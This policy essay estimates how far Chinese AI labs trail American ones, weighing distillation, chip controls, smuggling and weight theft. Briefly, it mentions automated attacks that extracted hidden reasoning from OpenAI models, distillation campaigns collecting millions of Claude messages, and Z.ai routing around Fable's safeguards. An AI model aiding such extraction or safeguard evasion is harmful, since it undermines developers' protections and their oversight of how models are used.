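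A better objection is that China may have stronger models than it has released. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume it doesn't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that private models favour the Americans and adds two months to their lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models back for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out.

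### What could stand in for the independent baseline

Although nobody can observe the independent baseline, analysts can look at what happens when a laboratory loses access to American outputs or chips.

The autumn of 2026 came close to such a test. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and American limits on rented chips took effect on 19 November. Eight days later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow from three to six months to as much as nine. That would mean the lost access had been saving three to six months. But this was a forecast, and the article didn't explain the calculation behind it. The two restrictions also came so close together that their effects will be hard to separate.

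ByteDance may provide a cleaner test of how much time distillation saves. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. Researchers could compare ByteDance's progress with that of rivals that kept distilling. The comparison would be imperfect, because ByteDance's earlier models may have learned from American ones and the company reportedly still trains on American chips abroad.

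ByteDance may also lose less by not distilling than a start-up would. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that labs inside large technology groups depend less on distillation because they can use data from the group's other businesses. Alibaba is a counterexample, since it is one of those groups and Anthropic has accused it of the largest distillation campaign so far.

The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Chinese executives at a Beijing conference in January blamed a shortage of computing power and American export controls for holding them back. Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 percent. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful. He thought China could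 catch up in three to five years and that the main obstacle was a lack of advanced chipmaking machines.

Money is another limit. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese start-ups were short of capital as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. They would therefore have less computing power than their American rivals even if they could buy any chip they liked.

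### Published estimates in months

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). As ChinaTalk describes it, IFP starts with the gap in computing power, of which the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how computing power has affected capabilities in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, from evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months.

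If every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, IFP's figures imply:

**13 months / log₂(16) = 13 / 4 = 3.25 months per doubling**

ChinaTalk argues that followers save more than 6.5 months because they benefit from more than distillation. For example, a lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice environments much more cheaply. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

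| Estimate | Method | Lag now | Lag without the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, in ChinaTalk | Converts computing power into months, then subtracts the effect of distillation | about 6.5 months | 13 months without distillation |
| ChinaTalk | Adds other benefits of following to IFP's estimate | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months |
| Khan, in Hindustan Times | Not given | 3 to 6 months | almost double without distillation |
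| Tom's Hardware | Not given | 3 to 6 months | up to 9 months after the autumn restrictions |
| Anthropic | Not given | several months | 12 to 24 months by 2028 |

All of these estimates concern general ability. CNAS thinks more controlled experiments, closer study of what Chinese developers say, and maps of the reseller trade could make them more precise.

IFP's estimate of 6.5 months could easily be too high. In one of DeepSeek's distillation experiments, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could see all its reasoning, while a company copying Claude sees less and starts with a much better student model, so it may gain less. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, called the impact of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February "very mixed".

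The result also depends heavily on the 16-fold figure. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, by a group of forecasters, assumes that America has only about five times as much computing power. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would produce a lead of:

**3.25 × log₂(5) ≈ 7.5 months**

This is barely more than the lag that IFP and ChinaTalk start from, so there would be almost no difference left for distillation to explain. The forecasters expect the gap to stay at three to six months. They estimate that Chinese companies spend about a quarter as much on chips as American ones, and that sanctions make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for them.

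Another possibility is that Chinese laboratories use their chips better. ChinaTalk's author doubts this because, as Anthropic also argues, more computing power allows more experiments.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Anthropic's forecast. A 12-month lead would require about 13 times as much computing power as China has, and a 24-month lead about 167 times as much. Anthropic cites a study which found that America would have about 11 times as much if it tightened its controls, or enough for an 11-month lead. Starting from IFP's 16-fold figure instead, suppose Chinese laboratories lost the 35 percent of their computing power that smuggled chips may provide. Their lag would grow by:

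**3.25 × log₂(1 / 0.65) ≈ 2 months**

If they also lacked distillation, they would be about 15 months behind. If IFP is right, the lower half of Anthropic's range is plausible. A 24-month lead would require something else, such as the American companies greatly speeding up their research.

### Whether the United States can close the routes

The developers report that their newest defences work well. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0 percent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra, but in only 0.2 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards. Anthropic says its measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Those measures might cost the company 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

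That may still leave distillers with plenty. Five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from Claude in five months, so a similar effort would now yield:

**180 million × 1 to 10 percent = 1.8 to 18 million messages**

DeepSeek's experiments used 800,000 examples. A flagship model needs more examples, and the messages that get through may contain less of the reasoning that makes them valuable. But ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't hide records of tool use, and Chinese developers appear to have copied coding with tools more than any other kind of work.

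RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone probably won't remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation more expensive or worsen its results. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

Once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others know it is worth trying, and no safeguard or law can prevent this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with little public information to work from.

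### How the routes combine and replace each other

A single model can benefit from several of these routes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire says the White House believes Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American laboratories. If so, nobody can attribute the model's quality to either one alone.

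IFP's figures suggest that distillation would be worth roughly as much to Chinese laboratories as having four times as many chips, because the 6.5 months it saves equal two doublings of computing power. This supports Elbaum's argument that chip controls can't preserve the American lead by themselves. The controls would still be useful, because even with distillation, Chinese laboratories would be in the position of a competitor with a quarter of America's computing power.

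Distillation and access to chips affect each other, so the time each saves can't be added to get a total. Distillation needs chips, so chip controls already make it less useful, and closing both routes could slow a laboratory less than the separate effects suggest. But distillation also reduces the number of chips needed for reinforcement learning, so a chip shortage would slow a laboratory more if it lost distillation too. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

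Stolen weights replace both distillation and training, so stricter limits on API access or on large training clusters would hardly matter to a thief.

Gains also spread between companies. As CNAS points out, once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's skills, others can distil its model freely. American companies therefore have to stop nearly every campaign. Suppose six companies try to distil a model and the provider has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

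**1 − 0.8^6 ≈ 74 percent**

If the successful company publishes its weights, the other five and the Chinese state can have them the same day. If it keeps them closed, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship, the gains spread more slowly.

| If the United States closes only this | A Chinese laboratory or agency can turn to |
|---|---|
| One American developer's API | Another American developer's API, or open models that have already learned from it |
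| All American APIs | Open models, stolen weights or more reinforcement learning, which takes more chips |
| Smuggling | Rented, licensed or Chinese chips |
| Rented chips abroad | Smuggled, licensed or Chinese chips |
| Theft of weights | An open model of similar quality a few months later |

Z.ai used the first of these alternatives when Fable's safeguards spoiled its hacking puzzles. Closing one route still hinders the follower because the alternatives are usually slower or more expensive.

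Adoption multiplies the gains from the other routes. An agency that can use a model against 200 targets gains more from a better model than an agency that can use it against ten. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release. This would give American services a head start and make distillers wait longer for a new model to copy.

### Whether a follower can overtake

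The Hindustan Times article compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Zhang Yiming gave a similar reason for ByteDance's ban. According to a paraphrase in the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said distillation would let the company keep closing the gap but make it hard to "truly surpass" the leaders. ByteDance may also have imposed the ban to avoid angering the White House, according to a report mentioned in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

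The newsletter compares China's position with that of the Soviet Union, which copied American chips so faithfully that it never caught up. But Chinese laboratories also invent things, such as DeepSeek's more efficient version of the attention mechanism in language models. The newsletter argues that such inventions mostly go into products that imitate American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made much the same point in 2024, when he warned that China would "forever be a follower" if it only imitated.

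A distilled model can still outperform the original at particular tasks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes the White House's statement that distilled models don't match the originals, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. A lead in hacking alone may be enough for a state that mainly wants to break into networks.

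AI-assisted research could leave followers further behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the usual lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides move at the same speed. If AI doubled the leader's pace, a six-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old pace, so a follower that hadn't sped up would need a year to make the same progress.

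It is unclear whether this acceleration has begun. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests show faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent data showed no recent acceleration as of August. Researchers at Chinese laboratories worry that self-improving AI may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. But MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, and several Chinese companies have used Claude for research. An American company could keep the acceleration to itself only by not selling the models that produce it.

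### How large a lead matters

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that America's lead over China limits how far democracies can slow AI development for safety, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if they slow down by more than the lead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, puts the lead at six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts."

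Amodei's limit assumes that China would keep advancing at the same speed. ChinaTalk questions this because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, distillers would also get it six months later, and the true gap might not shrink at all. Halving the computing power that American companies use for development would shorten their lead by less than one might expect, about three months at 3.25 months per doubling.

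The limit is more convincing for a long, complete halt. Chinese laboratories could catch up with the last American model in about half a year and then continue on their own, more slowly but with nobody ahead of them.

Ordinary safety rules would set the United States back much less than a halt would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that most proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If that means losing 2 percent of computing power, the loss on IFP's scale is about three days.

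Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the gap fluctuates much less than the alarm about it. When she asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and current policies imply that a bigger lead is always better. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

Qian attributes much of the alarm to Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's advantage in data is also doubtful, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and laboratories in both countries train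 on much the same web data.

Chinese models have trailed throughout the past year, but the gap has narrowed. On the capabilities index in SCSP's study, it fell from about 9 points in November 2025 to 5 points when Kimi K3 came out. AISI also found that open models' lag in hacking had shortened. A change of a few months may not matter much for general AI policy, but it can matter a lot to people defending computer networks.

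With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic. At that rate, each month of lead gives developers time for about 20 months of ordinary repairs, at least until the model can find no more bugs. But the repairs protect users only once they are installed. A hospital that takes a year to update its software would still be exposed after a six-month lead, but not after a thirteen-month one.
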